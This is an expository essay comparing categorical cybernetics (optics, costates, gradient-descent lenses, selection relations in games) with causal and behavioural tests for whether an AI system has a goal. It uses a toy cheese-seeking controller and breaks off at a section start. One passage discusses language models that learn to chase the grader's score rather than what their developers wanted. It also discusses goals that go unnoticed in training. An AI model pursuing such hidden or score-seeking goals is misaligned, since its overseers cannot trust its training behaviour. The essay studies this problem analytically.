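# Boundary objectives in categorical cybernetics compared with causal and behavioural criteria for agency

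## Supplied objectives, discovered goals and one example

Categorical cybernetics is a mathematical theory of systems that learn, choose or regulate something while exchanging signals with their surroundings. Whoever models a system with it also states the system's objective, such as an error that a neural network should make small or a payoff that a player should make large. Causal and behavioural criteria for agency are instead for people who have a finished system and want to know whether it has a goal and, if so, which one. Agency here means only goal-directedness, following MacDermott, Fox and colleagues in *Agency from a causal perspective*: a system has it if it behaves as though it were trying to push the world a certain way.

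A thermostat illustrates the difference between supplying an objective and inferring one from behaviour. The householder who turns the dial to 20 degrees supplies the objective. A visitor who finds the device unlabelled can only watch what it does, and two descriptions will fit: a reflex (heat whenever the room is colder than the setting) and a goal (keep the room near the setting). Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and note that the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws directly give its parabolic path, while someone who claims that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain the parabola.

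Developers of AI systems know what objective they trained a system on, but they have to test the system to infer what the training produced. Their position is rather like that of a theorist whom McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. The theorist studies a robot that somebody else built, for a purpose the theorist may not know, and wants to find every goal that fits its behaviour. There may be several. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field lacks an established method for attributing goals reliably.

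### Policy, utility and training

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The rule may involve chance. Orseau and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. A policy specifies how the system would act in every situation, including situations that never come up, but it doesn't specify why the system acts that way.

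A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a score, utility is usually given as a reward at each step, and a policy is judged by its expected return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines expected return as the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other policy achieves higher utility on average.

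Goals are hard to infer from behaviour largely because a utility function can have many optimal policies, each of which may also be optimal for many other utility functions. For example, a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal.

Training changes a policy, typically by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, to raise its score on some objective in some collection of situations. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and use the system elsewhere. In situations unlike its training, the system may fail, or it may competently pursue a goal that the training did not determine. Such competent pursuit is common enough to measure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave 108 maze-trained agents pairs of objects to choose between. A single score per object predicted the more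 popular choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the training objective did not require this consistency.

The supplied objective is a function, such as a loss, payoff or reward, that someone writes down and attaches to a system from outside. The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system actually steers towards. Anyone with access to the training code can look up the supplied objective, but finding the learned goal, if there is one, takes investigation. The older terms "outer objective" and "inner objective" cover similar ground, but an inner objective is something that the trained system itself optimises internally. The term "learned goal" implies nothing about the system's internal mechanism. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a system can pursue the wrong goal without an inner optimiser.

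### Where the two lines of work come from

Jules Hedges coined the term "categorical cybernetics" in 2019, after several years of work on a theory for building large games out of small ones. Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023) recalls that Hedges moved to Glasgow the following year and joined a group at the University of Strathclyde where a colleague was already treating machine learning with similar tools. CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022) defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems and groups it with learning and strategic analysis, because all three involve processes in which some information runs backwards. In a neural network, error signals travel back through the layers after the network computes a prediction, and in a game, payoffs come back to the players after they move. Bayes Centre's *Introduction to categorical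 cybernetics* (2023), which announces a talk by Hedges, adds Bayesian inference and the values that reinforcement learners compute to the list.

Such a two-way process is called an optic. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021), a controller acts on the forward direction and the objective is placed on the backward one. A footnote adds that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. A modeller who draws a system in this way has therefore described an agent rather than detected one.

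AI safety researchers began studying agency because they were worried about incentives. Ryan Carey, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and Tom Everitt, of DeepMind, founded a working group on causal models of incentives in late 2020, according to FHI. Its members drew diagrams of decision problems, marked one node as the decision and another as the utility, and derived what an agent in that situation would have reason to influence. So these researchers, too, began by supplying the objective. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) then asked their own field how anyone knows that such a diagram accurately represents a training set-up. They proposed an experimental criterion for agents, based on whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

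Work on "as-if" agency has a more philosophical origin in Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues want to state exactly what this treatment involves, and they stay agnostic about whether anything further separates a true agent from a thermostat. A theory of as-if agency can be developed without settling the decades-old argument about thermostats and guided torpedoes, which has started again over language models.

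### The controller and the cheese

A controller starts in the middle of three squares in a row, observes whether a piece of cheese is in the left or the right square, and makes one move, left or right. Because the floor is icy, a move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the controller the opposite way. Utility is 1 if the controller reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not, so expected utility is the probability of reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese is always on the right.

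The ice comes from a mouse example in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), and the view of the cheese comes from a similar example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). With two possible observations and two moves, there are four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Cheese on the right: reaches the cheese | Cheese on the left: reaches the cheese | Cheese on the left: ends in the right square |
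|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always left | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Avoid the cheese | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Only the first column of numbers is available in training, and "always right" and "go to the cheese" tie there. Both make the same move on every training trial, so a complete record of training, however long, contains no evidence for one over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal there for a proxy goal (here, ending in the right square) is also optimal for the true goal (here, reaching the cheese). A policy loses no score on such a level by pursuing the proxy as well as possible.

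A little variety in training may not help much. If the cheese is on the left in 2% of training trials, "always right" averages 0.74 and "go to the cheese" averages 0.75, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could end with either.

Knowing the supplied objective is not enough to identify the controller's goal. Suppose a second designer wants the controller to go to the right square whether or not the cheese is there, and writes her utility function accordingly. If the cheese is always on the right during training, her function returns the same values as the cheese function, so the same learning procedure and random seed produce the same controller. If the cheese is then placed on the left, the controller will fail to do what one of the designers wanted, whichever way it goes.

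Outside training, the two policies can be told apart quickly. An observer who sees the moves, and knows that the policy is one of these two, needs only one trial with the cheese on the left. If the observer sees only where the controller ends up, the ice makes each trial inconclusive, shifting the odds by a factor of three towards one policy or the other. Ten trials, eight of them ending on the left, favour "go to the cheese" by 3⁶, or 729, to 1. The observer has to think of putting the cheese on the left, which is easy with three squares but much harder with a system whose possible inputs nobody can list.

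### Some goal, this goal, and a goal nobody intended

Even a full table of a system's behaviour may not show whether it has a goal. "Always right" is the best possible policy for ending in the right square, so one may attribute that goal to the controller. But the controller would also always choose "right" if its steering had jammed, and the table would be the same. To distinguish the two cases, an observer would have to change something else, for instance by swapping the effects of the two moves and giving the controller a chance to learn about the swap. A controller that steers for the right square would then start to choose "left", while a jammed one would keep choosing "right".

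It is usually easier to test whether a system has a goal that somebody has named in advance than to look for an unknown one. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the two cases separately. When the utility function is known, they measure how well they can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues that function. When the utility function is unknown, they search a class of functions for the one that fits best. Their example of the second case is a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to change its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction.

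The two verdicts can differ for the "always right" controller. If the cheese is on the left and the right equally often, the controller reaches it half the time, as a coin toss would, and ends in the right-hand square three times out of four. A test for the goal of reaching the cheese is negative, but the system may still have a goal.

Whether a goal was unintended depends on what the system's makers intended, which cannot be determined from the system's behaviour alone. For the controller, the supplied objective can stand in for that intention, because the cheese was both supplied and intended, and "always right" departs from it. This substitution can fail for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies models that may have learned to aim at the verdict of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in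 training. Such a model behaves just like one that pursues what its developers wanted, as long as the grader rewards what they wanted.

The grader's score is the supplied objective, or very near it, so a model that optimizes for the score fits that objective extremely well but still has a goal that nobody intended. A check for departures from the supplied objective would flag the cheese-blind controller but not the score-seeking model. The difference matters, according to the essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, because an AI whose goal is a high score on the current task and one whose goal is long-run power may act alike in training but differently in deployment.

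### What it costs to tell the two policies apart

We can compare the accounts by asking whether each distinguishes "always right" from "go to the cheese" as pursuits of different goals, and what an observer must have and assume to get that answer. A modeller in categorical cybernetics needs no observations because she writes the objective in herself, and she gives both controllers the same one, the cheese. In McGregor and colleagues' account, the theorist needs the whole policy, including what the system would do after sequences of inputs it has never met. MacDermott and colleagues need to be able to run policies in the environment, and cannot work from a record of past behaviour alone. Kenton and colleagues need to change how the world responds to actions and let the system, or the process that trained it, adapt to the change.

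Arghal and colleagues also measure what goes on inside the network, because behaviour alone can mislead. A system may miss its goal because it lacks skill, as even the "go to the cheese" system does in one icy trial in four, and a system with a different goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal. The researchers list the assumptions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal: full observability, perfect maximisation of utility, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an experimenter free to design those environments. They think agents built from language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

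In the three-square example, an observer can stipulate nearly all of this, which makes it a generous test. But it is a harsh test for criteria that look for a description of behaviour that becomes shorter once it mentions a goal, because with only four policies to describe there is almost nothing to shorten. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection against the definition of Orseau and colleagues. The objection also limits what the example can show against such criteria, since they may fail on the controller merely because it is so small.

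## How an optic receives its objective

When an optic represents a neural network in training, it covers the prediction and how the error signal passes back through the layers. It does not cover the source of that signal, which contains the objective.

### Two passes and a stored state

Values cross the boundary of an optic in four places. An input from a set X enters on the left, and an output from a set Y leaves on the right. Later, feedback on the output, from a set Y′, enters on the right, and feedback on the input, from a set X′, leaves on the left. The usual notation for all this is (X, X′) → (Y, Y′). Capucci and colleagues build such an optic from three ingredients:

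- a set M of states that the process can store between the two passes
- a forward map X → M ⊗ Y, which turns an input into an output and something to store
- a backward map M ⊗ Y′ → X′, which combines the stored state with the feedback on the output to give feedback on the input

For ordinary functions, M ⊗ Y is the set of pairs (m, y). The more general symbol lets the same definition cover processes that involve chance.

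An optic for squaring a number turns 3 into 9 on the forward pass and stores the 3. The feedback it receives is a rate of change. If some error grows at rate b as the output grows, it grows at rate 6b as the input grows, because the slope of x² at 3 is 6. The backward map therefore multiplies b by twice the stored number. A programmer could equally store 6 and multiply b by that, which moves the doubling to the forward pass. Both versions behave identically at the boundary, and the definition treats them as the same optic. In general, M matters only up to relabelling, meaning that applying a function just before storing a state counts as the same thing as applying it just after retrieving the state.

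A process that can copy values can always store its whole input and compute anything else it needs during the backward pass. In that case an optic amounts to a lens, which has a forward map f: X → Y and a backward map f*: X × Y′ → X′. *Optics vs Lenses, Operationally* (2022) points out that the lens leaves out information about how the process runs. For example, the lens for squaring doesn't record whether a program given the input 3 stored that input or the derivative, 6.

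The controller on the icy floor needs the general form. Suppose the forward pass includes the slide across the ice, and the backward pass depends on whether the controller slipped. A lens keeps only the input, so the backward pass would have to rerun the slide, perhaps with a different result. An optic can store the original result. For the same reason, game theorists have to replace lenses with optics to model players who randomise, as Rischel (2025) explains in *Markov Fibrations*.

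Two optics join end to end if the output side of one matches the input side of the other. The forward passes run in order, the composite stores both states, and the backward passes run in reverse order. For lenses f and g, the composite backward map sends (x, z′) to f*(x, g*(f(x), z′)). If a tripling lens follows the squaring lens, 3 becomes 9 and then 27. On the way back, a feedback of 1 becomes 3 and then 18, which is the slope of 3x² at x = 3. For derivatives, the rule for joining lenses is the chain rule of calculus, and applying it repeatedly through the layers of a network is backpropagation.

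### Closing the output side

An optic with an open output side can't start its backward pass until something supplies feedback. A costate closes that side. It is an optic from (X, X′) to (I, I), where I is a set with only one element, so no information crosses the costate's right side in either direction.

A costate on (X, X′) is equivalent to a map k: X → X′ that specifies what feedback each value receives. The costate's forward map goes from X to M ⊗ I, which is isomorphic to M, and its backward map goes from M to X′, so composing them gives k. Conversely, any map k: X → X′ gives a costate that stores x and applies k on the way back. The two constructions are inverse to each other because the relabelling rule allows all the work in the forward pass to be moved into the backward pass.

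For the controller, the values are moves and the feedback is expected utility. With the cheese always on the right, the costate maps "right" to 0.75 and "left" to 0.25. The second designer, who wants the controller in the right-hand square with or without cheese, supplies the same costate. To distinguish the two objectives, a modeller has to add the position of the cheese to the output, so that the costate depends on both the position and the move. The two costates then differ on the pair (move right, cheese on the left), to which the first designer assigns 0.25 and the second 0.75. Rischel describes the feedback to a player as the information the player is "allowed to care about", and here the modeller decides how much information to include.

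Costates can be used to build optics as well as to supply objectives. CyberCat Institute's *Dependent optics II* (2025) starts from pairs of maps, X → Y forwards and Y′ → X′ backwards, that have no influence on each other. It then adds a costate for every map X → X′, along with whatever follows from combining the pieces, and obtains exactly the optics. Riley (2018) had proved in *Categories of Optics* that the construction freely adds costates of this kind. The stored state is the simplest case. The forward map outputs m alongside y, and a costate that returns m unchanged passes it to the backward map. A memory is therefore the same kind of component as an objective, except that an objective returns a judgement of its input instead of the input itself.

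### The parameter port

A learner also needs parameters to adjust. The Para construction adds them by replacing a map X → Y with a map P ⊗ X → Y, where P is a set of parameters. For example, the map (p, x) ↦ p·x multiplies the input x by an adjustable number p. When two such maps run in sequence, the composite has both sets of parameters.

Applying the construction to optics gives a parametrised optic, with forward map P ⊗ X → M ⊗ Y and backward map M ⊗ Y′ → P′ ⊗ X′. The backward map returns feedback X′ to whatever produced the input and feedback P′ to whatever set the parameters. Diagrams usually show inputs and outputs as horizontal wires and parameters as vertical ones, so a controller is drawn above the process it controls.

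Gradient descent is one such controller. Capucci and colleagues write it as a lens whose forward map passes the parameter on unchanged and whose backward map sends (p, ∇p) to p − α∇p, where ∇p is the feedback on the parameter and α is the learning rate. The lens converts the gradient that the parameter port would otherwise output into a new parameter.

Other training rules fit the same port. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) treats momentum, which carries over part of the previous change, as a lens with an extra stored value. Nesterov momentum also uses the forward map to move the parameter slightly ahead of its current value before evaluating the network. The optimiser Adam stores running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

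### One gradient step with two targets

A loss function compares a prediction ŷ with a target y. Cruttwell and colleagues make it a parametrised lens attached after the model, with the target as its parameter. This leaves the loss as an open output, which must receive feedback before the backward pass can begin. Capucci and colleagues close it with a costate that always returns 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to itself.

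In this example, the model is p·x with p = 2 and x = 3, the loss is ½(ŷ − y)² and the learning rate is α = 0.1. The forward pass computes the prediction ŷ = 6 and stores (p, x) = (2, 3). The loss lens turns the initial feedback of 1 into ŷ − y, the slope of the loss at the prediction. The model's backward map multiplies this slope by x to get the feedback on p, and by p to get the feedback on x.

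| | Target 5 | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 6 | 6 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feedback on the prediction | 1 | −1 |
| Feedback on p | 3 | −3 |
| Feedback on x | 2 | −2 |
| New p | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| New prediction for x = 3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

The model's optic is the same in both columns. The loss lens, its target and the constant 1 together form a costate on the prediction. The two systems differ only in this costate, which is ŷ ↦ ŷ − 5 in one and ŷ ↦ ŷ − 7 in the other.

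The loss is 0.5 in both columns, yet p moves in opposite directions. When the final costate is constant, only the slope of the loss reaches the model, so adding 100 to the loss everywhere would not change how p moves. Cruttwell and colleagues use the learning rate as this costate, with a constant value of −0.1, and let the optimiser add the result to p, which again gives 1.7 for the target 5. They also mention a costate that multiplies the learning rate by the loss, so that bigger errors cause disproportionately bigger steps. With the target 5, p would then move only to 1.85. This is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on half the square of the original loss.

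Ordinary training doesn't use the feedback on x, because the input comes from a data set. If the modeller moves the gradient-descent lens from the parameter port to the input port, the same feedback changes the input instead. With the target 5, x goes from 3 to 2.8, p stays at 2, and the prediction falls to 5.6. Deep dreaming uses this method to adjust a picture of a landscape repeatedly until a trained image classifier labels it a cat. What adapts therefore depends on where the modeller attaches an optimiser, not on the costate alone.

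### One signal, opposite updates

Whether a component works for or against a given signal also depends on the optimiser. Capucci and colleagues use the example of a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake images. The discriminator gives every image a score, which should be low for images from a real data set and high for fakes. The generator should learn to make fakes with a low score.

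In a toy version, each image is a single number. Let the generator be p·z with p = 2 and random input z = 1, so the fake image is 2. Let the discriminator be q·x with q = 3, so it outputs 6 for the fake image. A costate that always returns 1 starts the backward pass. The discriminator's backward map gives a feedback of 2 on q and 3 on the image, and the generator's backward map turns the feedback on the image into a feedback of 3 on p.

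The same signal leads the generator to reduce the loss and the discriminator to increase it, because their ports have different optimisers attached. The generator's port has gradient descent, which lowers p from 2 to 1.7. With q still at 3, the loss on a fake would fall to 5.1. The discriminator's port has gradient ascent, which is the same lens with the sign of α reversed. This raises q from 3 to 3.2, and with p still at 2, the loss on a fake would rise to 6.4.

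The discriminator also needs real images, since otherwise it could succeed by giving every image a high output. The diagram contains the discriminator twice, once for fakes and once for real images, and a copying map gives both copies the same parameter q. The backward pass of copying is addition, so the two feedbacks on q add up. Cruttwell and colleagues give fakes the label 1 and real images the label −1. If the real image is 1, it contributes −1 to the feedback on q, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and q rises only to 3.1.

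The costate alone does not determine which of the two networks maximises the cost and which minimises it. A supplied objective therefore has two parts, the feedback at the output side and the rule at the parameter port for using that feedback. (In models of games, this rule is a selection relation, which specifies the choices a player accepts.) The modeller also has some choice about where the output side ends. For the generator, the discriminator is part of the costate, because it plays the role that a loss function plays for an ordinary model. Since q changes at every step, the generator's objective also changes, although nobody edits it.

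### Reward and repetition

In slides on their framework, Capucci and colleagues draw the same diagram four times, changing only the labels. One case is variational inference, which fits an approximate probability distribution to data.

| Application | Closes the output side | Attached to the parameter port |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Loss function | Gradient descent |
| Game theory | Payoff function | Choice of strategies |
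| Variational inference | Data | Optimisation of parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Environment | Policy optimisation |

Reinforcement learning fits less neatly than the table suggests, because its objective is the total reward over many steps. A value function V maps each state in the set S to an estimate of the total discounted reward from that state on, so it is a costate on (S, ℝ). In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) combine V with an optic that represents one step under a fixed policy. The optic's forward pass moves to the next state and stores the reward r. Its backward pass receives the value v of the next state and returns γv plus the average of r, where γ is the discount factor. Attaching V to the output side of the optic gives another costate, which is a better estimate of the value.

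Suppose the controller goes back to the middle square after every move, the cheese is always on the right, the policy is to move right, and γ = 0.9. If the estimate starts at 0, attaching the optic once gives 0.75. Attaching it again gives 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.425, a third time gives 2.0325, and the estimates approach 7.5. With finitely many states and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, this procedure converges from any starting estimate.

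Here the closing costate holds the learner's current estimate rather than the designer's objective, and the reward enters through the optic's stored state. To see the reward arrive from outside, one has to draw the boundary around the agent instead. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto do this by separating three components. A model holds the adjustable numbers and derives a policy from them, an agent applies the policy, and an environment returns a new state and a reward after each action.

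Even with the reward fixed, the model's backward map can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the controller has just reached the cheese and received a reward of 1. It estimates the value of moving right next at 7 and of moving left at 6, but moves left as an experiment. The algorithm SARSA uses the estimate for the move actually made, and revises the value of the previous move towards 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, and revises the same value towards 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

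In reinforcement learning, one can estimate a policy's value by attaching an optic to a costate, but Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that one cannot improve the policy this way. Improving it requires comparing the values of several possible actions and picking the highest, whereas a single pass through an optic follows one course of events and returns one value. The step in which the learner prefers one action to another therefore lies outside the optic.

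A single run of an optic is also only one step of learning. CyberCat Institute says that nearly all applications outside game theory need repetition, which researchers had long handled only semi-formally. The definition in its *iteration optics* (2024) adds a memory M that persists between runs, an initial state in M ⊗ X, and an iterator M ⊗ X′ → M ⊗ X that turns the latest feedback into the next input.

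The model p·x illustrates this when x is fixed at 3, the target is fixed at 5 and only p changes. The costate maps p to the gradient 3(3p − 5). The memory holds the current p, and the iterator subtracts a tenth of the gradient from it. Starting from p = 2, the system produces 1.7, 1.67, 1.667 and so on, and the prediction error shrinks tenfold at each step. *Profunctor Optics, a Categorical Update* mentions a second approach to iteration, from joint work with Di Lavore and de Felice.

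Another gap concerns processes whose available options depend on what has happened so far. For instance, a controller at the right-hand end of the row can no longer move right. Lenses can handle such dependence and optics can handle chance, but for years no satisfactory theory covered both. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto leave dependent options aside for simplicity. Rischel has since developed a theory that covers both dependence and chance, and applies it to branching games and to training on randomly drawn data. Work on reinforcement learning is also moving outside category theory. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the optic approach as developing rapidly, and presents related structures in elementary terms for readers from optimal control.

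### What an open end makes possible

Earlier work placed the objective inside each learner rather than at the boundary. *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) fixed one error function and one step size for all learners. These learners accept targets instead of gradients, so when two of them run in sequence, the later one has to give the earlier one a target. The paper calls the map that produces this target a request function.

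For the model p·x with target 5, the input was 3 and the feedback on it was 2, so the request is 3 − 2 = 1. The earlier learner recovers the feedback of 2 by comparing its output of 3 with the requested 1. Encoding a gradient as a target in this way works only if the slope of the error function is invertible, which rules out some error functions. Cruttwell and colleagues remove this restriction by passing the 2 back directly and adding the loss as a separate component. They point out that machine learning in practice never had the restriction.

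Because the components are separate, each can also be changed on its own. In the Python library that accompanies the paper, a single line of code joins a network layer, an update rule, a loss and a learning rate, and users can swap the loss without changing the other three. A network that the researchers built this way to recognise handwritten digits was about as accurate as the same network in Keras, a standard library. The benefit is therefore in how people specify and recombine learning systems, since the experiment gives no reason to expect better learning.

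The same wiring also works without real numbers. Consider a circuit whose values are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The loss can be the sum of prediction and target, which is 1 exactly when they differ. The model p·x with p = 0 and x = 1 predicts 0. If the target is 1, the feedback on p is 1, and adding it to p changes p to 1, which corrects the prediction.

Parts that can be joined freely still have to be chosen well, because how a learner treats new inputs depends on its parameter space and optimiser as well as on its loss. CyberCat Institute's *Autodiff through function types* (2026) considers a learner whose adjustable parameter is an entire function. The backward pass works and produces a list of corrections, one for each training input. But plain gradient descent changes the function only at those inputs, so the learner memorises its training data. To do better, one has to describe the function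 with a limited set of numbers and train those, as in ordinary deep learning, so the network architecture still has to be designed.

When training ends, the developer detaches the loss and the optimiser and keeps the forward map, which in the example is multiplication by about 1.667. Gradient descent on the fourth power of the error would have approached the same number more slowly, so we can't tell from the number which of the two losses was used.

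## Agents as rules for choosing: selection relations

Gradient descent at a parameter port changes a parameter in small steps, whereas players in classical game theory compare all their options, including those they never take, and pick the best. To model these players, Capucci and colleagues attach a selection relation to the port. This relation is a rule that specifies which choices an agent accepts, given how choices lead to outcomes. It is the second place, besides the costate, where an objective can enter.

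### Accepting a choice in a context

Let X be the set of an agent's choices and R the set of possible outcomes. A context is a function k: X → R that gives the outcome of every choice. A selection relation is a set of pairs ε ⊆ X × (X → R), where (x, k) belongs to ε if the agent accepts the choice x in the context k. The standard example is argmax, for outcomes that are real numbers:

(x, k) ∈ argmax if and only if k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X.

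When the controller on the icy floor sees the cheese on the right, its context assigns 0.75 to "right" and 0.25 to "left", so argmax accepts only "right". If it could not see the cheese and both sides were equally likely, both moves would score 0.5 and argmax would accept both. Because of such ties, the theory needs a relation rather than a function that returns a single choice.

A selection relation covers every possible context, not just the one the agent faces. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, calls this the distinguishing feature of theories that build large games from small ones. A modeller can describe a player before specifying the rest of the game.

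The agent also doesn't have to maximise anything. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, give the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the prices are 20, 30 and 50, he orders the wine at 30, but if the restaurant adds one at 80, he orders the wine at 50. An economist could devise preferences that make this the best choice, but that would impose a rational explanation on what may only be a habit, whereas a selection relation can describe the pattern without assuming a cause.

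In another of their examples, three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, and one judge only wants to have voted for the winner. If the other two both vote for A, A wins whatever she does, so she accepts only a vote for A. A judge who wanted B to win would be indifferent between the two votes. If the other two disagree, her vote decides the contest, so she accepts either. The votes she accepts depend on how votes determine the winner, not only on who can win.

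The definition is broad enough to include things that hardly count as agents. A controller whose steering has jammed to the right has a selection relation too, which accepts "right" in every context. (The causal criteria treat the relation as something to measure, not something for the modeller to write down.)

### Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will do. The table gives typical payoffs, with the first player's payoff first.

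| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent has a context of the form X → R until the other's move is fixed. The Nash product therefore tests one pair of moves at a time. Let ε and δ be the selection relations of the first and second agents, and let k be the joint context that sends each pair of moves to a pair of payoffs. Fixing the second move at y gives the first agent a context k_y, and fixing the first move at x gives the second agent a context k_x. The Nash product ε ⊠ δ accepts (x, y) in the context k if (x, k_y) ∈ ε and (y, k_x) ∈ δ.

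If both agents use argmax, the pair (C, C) fails the test. With the second agent's move fixed at C, the first agent gets 3 from C and 5 from D, so it accepts only D. With the second agent's move fixed at D, the first gets 0 from C and 1 from D, so it again accepts only D. The same holds for the second agent, so the solution set, the set of all accepted pairs, is {(D, D)}.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In general, the Nash product of argmax agents accepts exactly the Nash equilibria in which players do not randomise. When players can randomise, Capucci and colleagues also exclude joint choices in which the players' moves are not independent, such as two players following the same coin toss, because the product represents players who cannot communicate.

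### One agent for both moves

Capucci and colleagues then attach a single agent to the same game, which makes both moves and maximises the sum of the payoffs. The sums are 6 for (C, C), 5 if exactly one move is D, and 2 for (D, D), so the solution set is now {(C, C)}. The moves and payoffs are unchanged, yet the two solution sets have no element in common.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector received 7 instead of 5, the sum for one-sided defection would be 7, and the agent would accept (C, D) and (D, C) instead.

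Unlike the original pair, the single agent controls both moves and adds up the payoffs. We can vary these two features separately, using the original payoffs.

| Agents attached to the game | Solution set |
|---|---|
| Two agents, each maximising its own payoff | (D, D) |
| Two agents, each maximising the sum | (C, C) |
| One agent maximising the sum | (C, C) |
| One agent that cannot trade one payoff off against the other | (C, C), (C, D), (D, C) |

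The agent in the last row has incomplete preferences, which Hedges and colleagues allow. It accepts a choice unless another choice leads to an outcome it ranks higher. It rejects (D, D) because both payoffs are higher under (C, C), but it does not rank the other three pairs against each other.

In this game, adding up the payoffs is enough to produce cooperation. In other games, joint control matters. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which three players move in turn, and the first and third always receive the same reward. All three going left is an equilibrium. If one player makes both the first and third moves, it no longer is, because she can switch both to "right" and do better. Two separate players with identical interests cannot coordinate that change.

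Merging players is therefore a substantive modelling decision. Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, observes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but none to form one, since its members have to agree on how to divide the payoffs. Similarly, the 2021 paper recommends building the game first and attaching the agents last, because the preferences of two separate agents don't determine what a combined agent would prefer.

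### Payoffs, rewards and open games

The modeller can add the payoffs in the game or in the agent. In the first case, the backward pass adds them before they reach the parameter port, so an ordinary argmax agent receives one number. In the second, the port delivers both payoffs to an agent whose selection relation maximises their sum. Both descriptions accept only (C, C), and Capucci and colleagues call them equivalent but not the same.

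They make this distinction by separating the payoffs that enter at the output side from the rewards that the agent optimises. An intrinsic utility function computes the reward from the strategy, the input and the payoff. Suppose the controller sees the cheese on the right, so its payoffs are 0.75 for "right" and 0.25 for "left". If the backward pass deducts 0.6 for moving right, perhaps to account for the energy used, the rewards are 0.15 and 0.25, and argmax accepts only "left". The agent then maximises its reward but gets the lower payoff.

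Earlier versions of the theory left rewards implicit. They described an open game by a set of strategies, a forward map, a backward map and an equilibrium function, which lists the acceptable strategies for each input and payoff function. CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) summarises the newer view, in which open games are parametrised lenses "weighted" by selection functions.

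A parametrised optic and a selection relation ε determine an open game. Closing the optic with an input and a payoff function gives a function K from strategies to rewards. The equilibrium function returns the set of strategies ω for which (ω, K) ∈ ε.

The agent cannot be recovered from the open game in the same way. For example, an agent that maximises a reward equal to its payoff and one that minimises a reward equal to its payoff with the sign reversed accept the same strategies in every context, so they yield the same open game. So do the two descriptions of the agent that makes both moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An equilibrium function covers every possible payoff function, far more than an observer could learn by watching a system in a few situations. If even this much information leaves several possible agents, a record of behaviour will too.

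Capucci later objected that this framework, which he had helped to develop, contains no agents. He argued that an agent should be a process connected to the parameter port, as gradient descent is, whereas the selection relation is only a label that the analyst applies to the port after the game has run. In his revised version, the backward pass carries the whole payoff function instead of a single payoff, and each player is a lens that receives this function and returns the set of moves it would accept.

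In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when both players currently cooperate, each receives the function C ↦ 3, D ↦ 5 and returns {D}. Both also return {D} for every other pair of current moves, so (D, D) is the only pair in which each player would accept their own current move. The Nash equilibria are thus fixed points of the system's own dynamics. The revision makes games look much more like gradient-based learning, with the payoff function acting as the error signal. But the modeller still chooses the rule that turns this function into acceptable moves.

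### Solution sets for the controller

In the running example, we can treat the controller's four policies as the choices and use argmax as the selection relation. The context assigns each policy its average score. The table compares the training context, where the cheese is always on the right, with one where it is on each side half the time.

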